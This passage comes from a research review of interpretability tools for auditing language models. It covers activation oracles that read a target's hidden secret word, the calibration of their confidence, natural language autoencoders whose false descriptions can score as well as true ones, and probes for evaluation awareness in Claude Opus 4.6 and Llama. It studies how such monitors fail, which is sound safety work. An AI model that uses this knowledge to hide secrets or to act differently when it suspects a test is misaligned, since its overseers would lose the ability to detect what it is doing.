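Bersia and Gaintseva report 94, 71 and 35 per cent as averages over all five situations, but in their detailed results these figures are for hints alone. The averages over all five are 64, 35 and 14 per cent.

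The oracle trained on the target's own word should have been the specialist, but it did worst. Bersia and Gaintseva call it a "concept-specific anti-reader", though the oracles trained on other words also got worse, and with identical text they nearly stopped working. There seems to be a general loss from training on any of these copies and a further loss for the copy's own word. Both losses were smaller when half of the target's fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, with scores for hints of 78, 73 and 66 per cent. With strict targets trained only on the game, the scores were 44, 39 and 37 per cent, and for "wave" the oracle trained on that word beat the oracles trained on others.

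The best evidence that the further loss is specific to one word comes from a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The oracles all received the same activations from this target, so differences between targets couldn't explain the result. When the target gave hints, the oracle trained on the original model assigned an average probability of 0.060 to "leaf" and 0.320 to "moon". The oracle trained on "leaf" assigned them 0.011 and 0.239, so the probability of "leaf" fell by most of its value and that of "moon" by a quarter. The oracle trained on "moon" assigned them 0.069 and 0.143.

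Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the cause. Every activation the specialist was trained on came from a model with the same secret, so traces of that secret never helped it choose between answers. The specialist may have learned to ignore them.

The control with identical text is also good evidence that an oracle can read something from the target. The oracle trained on the original model was right 68 per cent of the time, while an oracle using only the text could have been right at most 20 per cent of the time.

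The unrelated requests, which Bersia and Gaintseva treat as a negative control, are harder to interpret. The zeros show that no oracle named one of the five words by default, because it would then have been right about the target with that word. But the scores count only correct words, so an oracle that always answered "apple" would also score zero. The targets also still had their secrets, so measuring false alarms would require giving the oracles activations from the original model, which has no secret, and allowing "there is none" as an answer.

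### Checking whether the word was still there

Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes to tell from a target's activations which word it was hiding, if any. The probes were over 98 per cent accurate in every situation, including unrelated requests, where guessing would give 17 per cent. But the training and test data came from the same 20 copies, so, as they acknowledge, a probe could have learned to recognise each copy by some other trace of its fine-tuning.

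They also subtracted the original model's average activation from each copy's and used the target's output layer to turn the difference into a ranking of all 151,936 tokens. For hints from cooperative targets trained only on the game, "leaf", "moon" and "wave" ranked in about the top six, while "book" ranked around 965th. For unrelated requests, the best rank for any of the words was about 350. Information about the word was therefore much easier to find when the target was using it. The oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 per cent of the time from the same activations, which is the simplest evidence that the word was present in the hints.

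The word also seems to have been represented inside the oracles that failed to name it. A probe on a late layer of those oracles identified the target's word about 93 per cent of the time for hints, against 20 per cent by guessing, although it too could have been recognising individual copies. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's own fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They conclude that the failure arises when the oracle turns its internal representation into an answer. This test used only 20 sets of activations per word. It also covered only oracles reading their own word, so the improvement could partly come from undoing the general loss.

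### Hits, false alarms and d′

When an explainer makes yes-or-no judgements, researchers can separate its ability to detect a property from its readiness to say "yes". They need two rates. The hit rate is the share of cases with the property in which it says "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the property in which it says "yes". Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

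d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The idea is that each case gives the explainer some amount of evidence, and it says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. If the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of case, d′ stays the same, because it measures the distance between their averages.

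An explainer with 70 per cent hits and 40 per cent false alarms has a d′ of 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78. An explainer with 90 per cent hits and 69 per cent false alarms has about the same d′, despite its higher hit rate. An explainer that can't detect the property at all has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0. In Jakkli and colleagues' test with missing puzzle facts, the oracle changed its verdict in 1 of 54 cases, and d′ was at most about 0.05.

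A threshold can also hide a real ability, as Bauer and colleagues found with sycophancy. Their overall hallucination score averages four different tasks, including naming the subject area and predicting a number, so an auditor can't use it as the false-alarm rate for any single judgement.

Even an explainer with a useful d′ can be wrong in most of its positive judgements when the property is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a secret. The explainer with 70 per cent hits and 40 per cent false alarms will flag 7 of those 10 and 396 of the other 990. Only 7 of its 403 positive judgements, or fewer than 2 per cent, are right. In a test with equal numbers of models with and without secrets, 64 per cent would be right.

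For half of the positive judgements to be right at this base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.7 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, an auditor would need about 420 negative controls, even if none of them produced a false alarm.

### The order of the options

An explainer may also favour whichever option comes first in a forced-choice question. If "evaluation" always comes first, this bias will look like a tendency to detect evaluations. It can even produce a high d′ if "evaluation" comes first for the positive cases and second for the negative ones.

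Researchers should therefore ask about each activation with the answer options in both orders. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* when they asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They averaged the difference between the oracle's logits for the two answers over both orders. If the activation contributes s to that difference, and a preference for the first option contributes b in one order and −b in the other, the average is s. This removes a preference for a position, but a preference for the word "evaluation" would be part of s in both orders. Researchers would still need negative controls to detect it.

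### When the added vector causes the "yes"

Activation oracles answer while vectors from another model are added to their activations, and that disturbance might make them more likely to answer "yes" whatever the vectors contain. Most of the evidence on this comes from injected-thought experiments like Lindsey's. Those experiments test models' reports about themselves, but the same controls would work for oracles.

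One control is to inject the concept's vector and ask an unrelated question whose answer is normally "no". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this didn't make Claude Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found the opposite with an absurd question, "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" The model it tested always answered "no" without a vector but often answered "yes" with one, though it was still more likely to report an injected thought than to claim impossible bodily experiences.

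The evidence for detection looks much stronger with some control questions than with others. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points on questions about injected thoughts and by less than 0.2 points on questions with obvious answers. But on questions that the model often got wrong, the change was as large as 25.8 points, and in several conditions these questions shifted more than the ones about injection. Easy questions may be a poor control because the model is too sure of the answers for a disturbance to matter. Random noise of the same length as the vector had almost no effect, so the vector's content did play some part.

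Researchers can also require the model to name the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) added to a vision-language model's activations a direction that made the model report injections more often. Under one prompt, the model reported injections in 80 per cent of trials, often with the right concept, and gave one false alarm on 12 neutral images. With so few images, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 38 per cent. Under another prompt, the same direction raised the false-alarm rate to 83 per cent, and the model reported thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness" that nobody had injected.

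### Five ways to measure an oracle's confidence

A confidence score for each answer could let auditors ignore an oracle's guesses. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of getting confidence scores from oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

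They used the secret-word task with 20 words. For each word, they ran the target on 100 prompts and asked the oracle three differently worded questions about each, for a total of 6,000 samples per method and oracle. Without activations, an oracle could again be right at most 5 per cent of the time.

In forced choice, the researchers calculated the probability that the oracle would give each of the 20 words as its answer, rescaled these to add up to 1, and took the highest as its confidence. The other methods let the oracle write its answer freely. One used the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, and another used the probability of the answer's tokens. The researchers also asked the oracle to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, or calculated how likely it was to choose "very high" from five confidence labels.

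The expected calibration error sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

A method could get an error near zero by giving every answer the same score, equal to the overall accuracy, but those scores wouldn't help anyone pick out the right answers. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four oracles.

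| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement of 20 answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Written number | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence numbers the oracles wrote are no guide to whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right on only 22 per cent of samples. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to write higher numbers when it was wrong.

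If the auditor can list the possible answers in advance, forced choice is the best method. At least 98 per cent of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing. On those samples, forced choice produced the right word 32 to 48 per cent of the time. Torrielli and colleagues explain that generic words had taken probability away from the secret one. An oracle's free-text answer can therefore understate what the oracle has extracted from the activations.

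If the auditor can't list the possible answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling several and measuring how much they agree. Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Without labelled examples, the default of 1.0 is reasonable. With five known secret words, an auditor can choose the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy. With more labelled data, the probability of a single answer works about as well after rescaling, and it requires one answer instead of 20.

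Calibration on some secret words carries over only partly to others. For Qwen3-8B, rescaling the answer's probability reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.02 when the same words were used for fitting and testing, but fitting on ten words and testing on the other ten gave an error of 0.13. The words also differ greatly in difficulty. With sampled answers, the same oracle was right about "moon" 83 per cent of the time and about "rock" 12 per cent of the time.

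### What a calibrated score leaves open

Every target in this study hid one of the 20 words, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Forced choice must pick one of those words, so its top word always scores at least 5 per cent, even for a model with no secret. The most confident half of its answers was right at least nine times in ten, but only because every target hid a word. For illustration, suppose that one model in 100 has a secret, and that models without one get answers at 80 per cent confidence just as often as models with one. Then fewer than 1 in 100 of those answers would be right.

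Confidence also doesn't reliably reveal an oracle's blind spots. In an example from Bersia and Gaintseva, the oracle trained on "leaf" read hints from a target that hid "leaf". It gave its top answer a probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. The oracle trained on the original model gave its top answer a slightly lower probability, 0.80, but gave "leaf" 0.63.

A calibrated score also doesn't show where an answer came from. In the secret-word task, Torrielli and colleagues found that answers copied from the target's prompt usually got lower scores than correct ones. But the prompt never contained the secret, so copying always gave a wrong answer. When the text gives the right answer, an oracle that recovers it should be confident and correct, so its score will be well calibrated.

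An oracle can be perfectly calibrated while relying on its own knowledge instead of the target model's internals. Suppose it guesses people's countries from their names, is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence. It will still answer, with 80 per cent confidence, that Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan when the target has learned that he is French.

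## Scoring an explanation by whether it predicts or rebuilds the activation

An auditor can score a description of an activation even when nobody knows the correct description. The auditor gives the description to a second model and measures how well that model can work out the activation from it. Researchers first used this method to score labels for single neurons, and NLAs use a similar score as their training signal.

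### Predicting a neuron's activity from its label

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 was given passages marked with the neuron's activations and generated a label. Another copy of GPT-4 then used the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token in unmarked passages. The score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Of roughly 307,000 neurons, only a little over 1,000 had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

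Even a wrong label can score that high. Suppose a neuron is active on every four-digit number, and GPT-4 labels it "years". A sample of 1,000 tokens of history writing contains ten four-digit numbers, nine of which are years. The second model predicts activity on those nine, misses the tenth and scores 0.95. In 1,000 tokens of price lists, where only one of the ten four-digit numbers is a year, the same label scores 0.31. Šekrst and Geld point out that Bills and colleagues warned of this limitation: their test can't distinguish a label that describes what the neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it.

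Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested these labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the texts that fit the label and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether a neuron labelled with a concept affected how the model used that concept. Even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates, and the interventions had little or no effect. A neuron can be reliably active on a concept that the model handles elsewhere, and predicting its activations accurately would not reveal this.

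### Labels for an untrained network

If a labelling method is applied to a network that has learned nothing, its score there can't be evidence that it has found something the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues made this argument about other explanation methods in 2018, and Šekrst and Geld cite it against NLAs.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the control for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), training sparse autoencoders on models with random weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of directions, or features, which a language model can then label. The labels for features from the random models scored about as well as the labels for features from trained models.

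An explanation can score well even when the target is a random network. Such a network still turns different words into different vectors, so some direction in its activations will respond to "dog", and "the word dog" is then an accurate label. But the label describes the input, not anything the network learned. Researchers need to compare a score with the score on a randomised copy of the target to find out how much of it reflects what the target learned. The same control would work for an NLA, because a random network's activations also depend on the text and can be rebuilt from a good enough description of it.

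### How a natural language autoencoder is trained

An NLA describes each activation instead of labeling a neuron, and reconstructs the whole vector instead of predicting the neuron's activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

Both halves of the NLA start as copies of the target. The verbalizer, a complete copy, reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The researchers replace one token's embedding in this prompt with the activation, scaled by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into a guess at the original one.

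A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy writes nonsense, because it has never encountered a late activation where a word should be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, save the target's activation at the last token and ask Claude Opus 4.5, which never sees the activation, to describe the text so far. They prompt it for the features that a language model "must be 'thinking about'" when it predicts the next word. They then train the verbalizer to write Claude's summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

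Reinforcement learning comes next. For an activation h, the verbalizer writes a description z, the reconstructor turns z into ĥ, and the verbalizer's reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ‖².

With the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to map the new descriptions back to the activations they describe. The researchers scale all activations to length 1, so the descriptions only have to convey a direction.

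This reward does not require the descriptions to be in English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. The warm start and this penalty keep the descriptions readable. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a very similar design, also with a reconstruction reward and a KL penalty.

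The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that the verbalizer has put 70 per cent of the target's thoughts into words, because much of the score could come from the input text. In a small replication, Zhang and Turner (2026, *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*) trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B and got a final FVE of 0.70. Before any reinforcement learning, their reconstructor had apparently already reached 0.61 using summaries that Claude wrote from the text alone. That score is in effect a text-only baseline, which the trained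 verbalizer beat by 0.09.

### A true and a false description with the same score

Imagine activations with only two dimensions, each of length 1, that average out at (0, 0). The denominator in the formula for FVE is then 1. At the end of a message to a customer, the target's activation is (1, 0), and the verbalizer could write either of these:

- "An apology to a customer. The model is about to soften bad news."
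- "An apology to a customer. The model is about to blame the customer."

Suppose the first is true. The reconstructor turns it into (0.8, 0.6) and the second into (0.8, −0.6). Both have the same error:

(1 − 0.8)² + 0.6² = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40.

The truth and the falsehood both receive a reward of −0.40. If the NLA did this well on every activation, its FVE would be 0.60, which is within the reported range.

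The reconstruction from the true description is off because that description fits many activations, and the reconstructor can at best output something like their average. A vaguer description may even score better. If "an apology to a customer" alone were reconstructed as (0.96, 0.28), the error would be only 0.08, so the verbalizer would improve its score by leaving out what the target was about to do.

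Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how editing a description changes the reconstructed activation in a released natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions. Before any edits, the reconstructions pointed about 22 degrees away from the real activations. Changing one word of a description, such as "trademark" to "copyright", moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but at nearly a right angle to the existing error. Edits that made one claim false increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording worsened the score much more than a false claim did.

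A true description can also fail to improve the score. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the verbalizer's description is "horizontal", it rules out half of them. The remaining two are opposites, so whichever direction the reconstructor picks, its average squared error is 2. If it picks (1, 0), for example, the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average error is also 2 with no description, so the score is the same with or without "horizontal".

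### The developers' own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that good reconstruction wouldn't prove the explanations were informative, so they also tested the NLAs at several points in training. In each of five evaluations, they knew something the activation ought to contain, and a grader tried to recover it from the explanation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 per cent on classification questions. The researchers add that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five evaluations, so they use the results to compare NLAs with each other. That is reasonable, but the results don't rule out text inversion.

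They argue that an NLA can't simply copy its input because the descriptions are under 500 tokens and many of the texts are longer. But copying the useful part might be enough, and they did see explanations that quoted sentences from the text.

They also tested whether the verbalizer and the reconstructor shared a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. Denamganaï found much the same on Qwen. The typical paraphrase by a model outside the pair moved the reconstruction by 2 per cent of the distance to another activation's description. But one paraphrase in twenty moved it by over 25 per cent, and nothing in the wording indicated which ones would.

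False claims about the input text were common. Zhang and Turner found that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of those about named people and things and 24 per cent of those about details. Most false claims were on topic. For example, given a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

To test whether the reconstructor could detect these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those that were on topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both results hold on average but are noisy for individual texts, so the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier.

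The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although it should have fallen if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. One possible reason is that training penalizes false claims very little. It discourages a false claim only if the claim makes the reconstruction worse than the text the verbalizer would otherwise have written there would have, and that text may be another guess.

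The researchers also trust claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which they checked on the last ten tokens of each text. Recurrence is useful but fallible evidence, because the same verbalizer writes every explanation with the same biases. The NLA that kept writing "book" for models hiding other words would pass this test even though its claim was false. An auditor should also check how often a recurring claim appears in explanations of unrelated texts.

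### False claims that help the reconstruction

Zhang and Turner directly tested how much of an explanation must be true for it to reconstruct the activation well. They changed the warm start by telling Claude to write false statements about each text, then trained the NLA as usual. Another Claude model judged whether the claims in the resulting explanations were "plausible", which is Zhang and Turner's term for claims that are true of the text.

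| Claude's summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, though one is about ten times as likely as the other to make a plausible claim. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in FVE but barely reduced the false claims. It also made the ordinary NLA's explanations less accurate.

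The claims the judge counted as false still contained information. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to make everything up, and both trained NLAs often did the same. On a text that broke off at "exer", both NLAs named that fragment and mentioned exercise programmes, though they also invented a lot. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA only on the part of Claude's summaries about the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the score may therefore come from naming the last word, which an auditor can read in the transcript.

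False details can also help reconstruction when they vary regularly with the input. Lek and colleagues quote a text that gives a performer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA gave three incorrect names in place of the real one, including "Tracy Ellzell". These would mislead a reader about who he is, but the reconstructor could still use them to recover that the passage was about somebody's real name, and perhaps roughly what that name sounded like.

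A claim that appears in every explanation doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to each of Claude's summaries, reinforcement learning removed it from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 steps. This is some evidence that an NLA won't keep an arbitrary opinion just because Claude put it there. But a false claim that appears only with one type of text could survive, because it helps the reconstructor identify the type of text.

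Lek and colleagues found the same combination of useful information and false claims when they retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. To measure usefulness, they took pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and tested whether a judge could tell from the explanation who had lent the book. The judge got better results as training went on, but the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support also rose, to 78 to 84 per cent.

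That increase during training conflicts with the flat rate in the Claude models. Lek and colleagues studied much smaller targets, and the studies count errors differently. Lek and colleagues count a claim as confabulated if the text before the activation doesn't support it, which could include an accurate claim about what the target was about to write. Their percentages are not error rates for claims about the target's processing, and nobody has measured those rates. But they used the same measure throughout training, so the increase still needs an explanation.

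### Identifying a state and describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that these problems arise because a description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the changed wording moved the reconstructed vector.

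Their other example comes from an earlier Anthropic experiment. Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model arrived at Texas. The researchers tested the feature's role by replacing Texas with California inside the model, which then answered "Sacramento", but a reconstruction score includes no equivalent test.

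Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would accept much of this. They write that their objective doesn't require an explanation to relate to the activation's content, and they use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other methods. They also concede that a verbalizer might infer things that go beyond the activation. Their main defence is that the verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less to infer from than a model that reads the whole conversation, and that its training rewards a full account of that activation. Šekrst and Geld reply that such an account could identify the state completely and still leave out what the state does.

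The two parts are harder to separate in practice than in their examples. If the target's activation differs depending on whether it plans to end a line with "rabbit" or "mouse", then naming the plan also helps identify the activation. A claim about a state's role can therefore earn reward. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, editing such claims produced vectors that could change the target's output. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say that the score depends only on where the words move the vector, so a false claim that moved it to the same place would have scored just as well. This means the reward can favour true claims about a state's role when they happen to move the vector closer to the activation than false ones do, but it provides no way to tell when that is the case.

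They also reinterpret the claim-deletion experiment. On their reading, true claims mattered most because they were closest to the text's content, followed by on-topic falsehoods and then unrelated ones. The results fit this reading, but they also fit a reconstructor that responds to truth, because an on-topic falsehood is partly true. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still correctly implies that the text is about Korean history. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about claims concerning the target's reasoning. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measures how much reconstruction quality drops when a claim is reversed, and describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

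Denamganaï's experiment comes closer to separating truth from topic, because its false descriptions differed from the originals in only one claim. He used the reconstructor to rebuild the activation from each of two descriptions and checked which result was nearer to the real activation. The original description was nearer in all 320 comparisons with a description of some other conversation. Against a copy of itself with one claim changed, it was nearer only 60 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 47 to 73. Since that interval includes 50 per cent, the reconstructor may be no better than chance at detecting a single false claim.

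This test has a flaw that could make the reconstructor look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true, but Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or didn't support 93 per cent of the claims made by a released NLA for the same model. If the NLA had already invented the detail that Denamganaï changed, both versions were false and the reconstructor had no correct one to prefer. Repeating the test with claims first checked against the conversation would show how much this matters. Even then, the test would cover only claims about the input, which should be the easy ones.

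An NLA explanation is also harder to refute than the neuron labels. The label "years" applies to every passage, so a price list that activates the neuron would show the label is wrong. An NLA writes a new description for each activation and is scored on that activation alone, so a wrong claim about the target's intentions makes no prediction that the next text could contradict.

### Rewarding something else

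Lek and colleagues tried to fix the reward with a version called Flow-NLA. They add random noise to the activation and give the reconstructor both the noisy vector and the description. The reward depends on how much the description helps the reconstructor remove the noise, across many noise levels. In their example with four directions, a noisy vector might be about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The description "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose (1, 0), so the verbalizer now earns some reward for it.

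| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The explanations remained about as useful in most tests and contained fewer writing errors. Still, the text did not support most of their claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward also favours any wording that helps predict the activation, which may include false wording.

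Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to prefer true descriptions to closely matched false ones, which would require a supply of descriptions known to be true. Preliminary work posted on a forum used a simpler method, giving the verbalizer extra reward for names and numbers that occur in the input text. On one model, the share of names and numbers in the explanations that also occurred in the input rose from 12 to 42 per cent, with no loss of FVE. But this method can only correct claims about the input. It can't correct a claim that the target model is hiding something or is about to soften bad news, because the input has no passage to match such a claim against.

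## Changing what the target reads and checking whether the explanation follows

An auditor can't check the claim "the target suspects a test" against the input text, but can check what the claim implies about other inputs. If a far-fetched story made the target suspicious, a more ordinary story should make it less so. The auditor can run a stimulus-response test by rewriting the story, running the target again and seeing whether the explanation changes as expected.

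Suppose an NLA's explanations of a programming conversation keep mentioning that the user is a beginner. To test this, the auditor would:

1. Change one thing. "I started Python last week" becomes "I started Python ten years ago", and the rest of the conversation stays the same.
2. Write down the expected result, here fewer mentions of a beginner, before reading any new explanations. Almost any edit alters the wording of an explanation somewhere, so an auditor who reads first will probably find a change that seems to fit.
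3. Make another change that should have no effect, such as replacing "laptop" with "desktop". If mentions of a beginner fall just as much, the explanations are reacting to edits in general.
4. Try values in between, such as a month and a year. Mentions should fall as the user's experience grows.

An explainer that ignores the activation will fail this test, and so will one that always gives the same answer. But an explainer can pass through text inversion, because if it recovers "last week" from the activation, its explanation can change when the phrase does. A better test varies something the target has to interpret, such as the mistakes in the user's code. However, code with more mistakes may also be shorter or simpler, and the explanation may be following length or simplicity instead.

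### Tests and things that look like tests

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This count misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, so a model that mentions tests less often may be recognising them more often. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it brought up being evaluated unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

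Several studies have looked for this recognition in activations, using probes trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat. But benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose with a two-by-two design. She took exam-style questions from benchmarks and first messages from real chats, then had a language model rewrite some of the chat messages as exam questions. For the fourth combination, a test that looks like chat, she used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark.

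She trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for only the two usual combinations, and another on its activations for all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations.

| Purpose and layout | Probe trained on two combinations | Probe trained on four |
|---|---|---|
| Test, exam layout | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, chat layout | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real use, exam layout | 94.5 | 7.2 |
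| Real use, chat layout | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the first probe, giving a real request an exam layout raised the rate by 94.5 points. Changing the purpose while keeping the exam layout changed the rate by only 4.3 points. A researcher who had tested only the usual two combinations, evaluations with an exam layout and real requests without one, would have mistaken the probe for a nearly perfect detector of evaluations.

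Devbunova also tested chat messages rewritten in formal academic language without the exam layout. The probe still flagged about zero per cent of them, so it wasn't responding to formality. In her first set of exam-style rewrites, the rewriting model had accidentally introduced a second change by filling in answers in some of them, and the probe flagged only 55 to 70 per cent of the set. Once she removed the answers, the rate rose to 94 or 95 per cent.

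The second probe could have learned to recognise datasets, because Devbunova trained and tested it on prompts from the same ones, and all the tests that look like chat came from one dialogue benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) may therefore be too generous in citing the probe as having recovered a genuine signal of context. The 100 per cent for tests that look like chat is suspicious because the first line of an everyday dialogue gives Llama little reason to think it is being tested, and Devbunova herself calls these prompts an approximation. Testing the probe on prompts from new sources would show whether it had learned anything more general.

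Layout matters in other models too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 37 open-weight models, the ability to detect evaluations largely followed benchmark format. It also reports an internal signal separate from this ability.

### Three tests of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower Opus 4.6's belief that it was being evaluated, then checked whether the NLA's explanations changed as predicted.

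For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA explain the activation at each. A grader checked the explanations for references to a test or benchmark, and they counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

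This rule amplifies rare errors. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test for no good reason, and such errors were independent, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and advise using the rates only to compare conditions. A rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

The first comparison set 16 evaluations (seven of alignment and nine of capabilities) against transcripts of real use. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in each of 10 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's announcement reports rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified,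 and under 1 per cent on conversations from claude.ai.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4 per cent for Claude Code as an approximate noise floor. But that figure comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent, and an evaluation with a rate just above 5 per cent is hard to distinguish from real programming work. The 26 per cent on SWE-bench is much more convincing. The claude.ai figure is below 4 per cent, but everyday conversations are a poor match for programming tasks.

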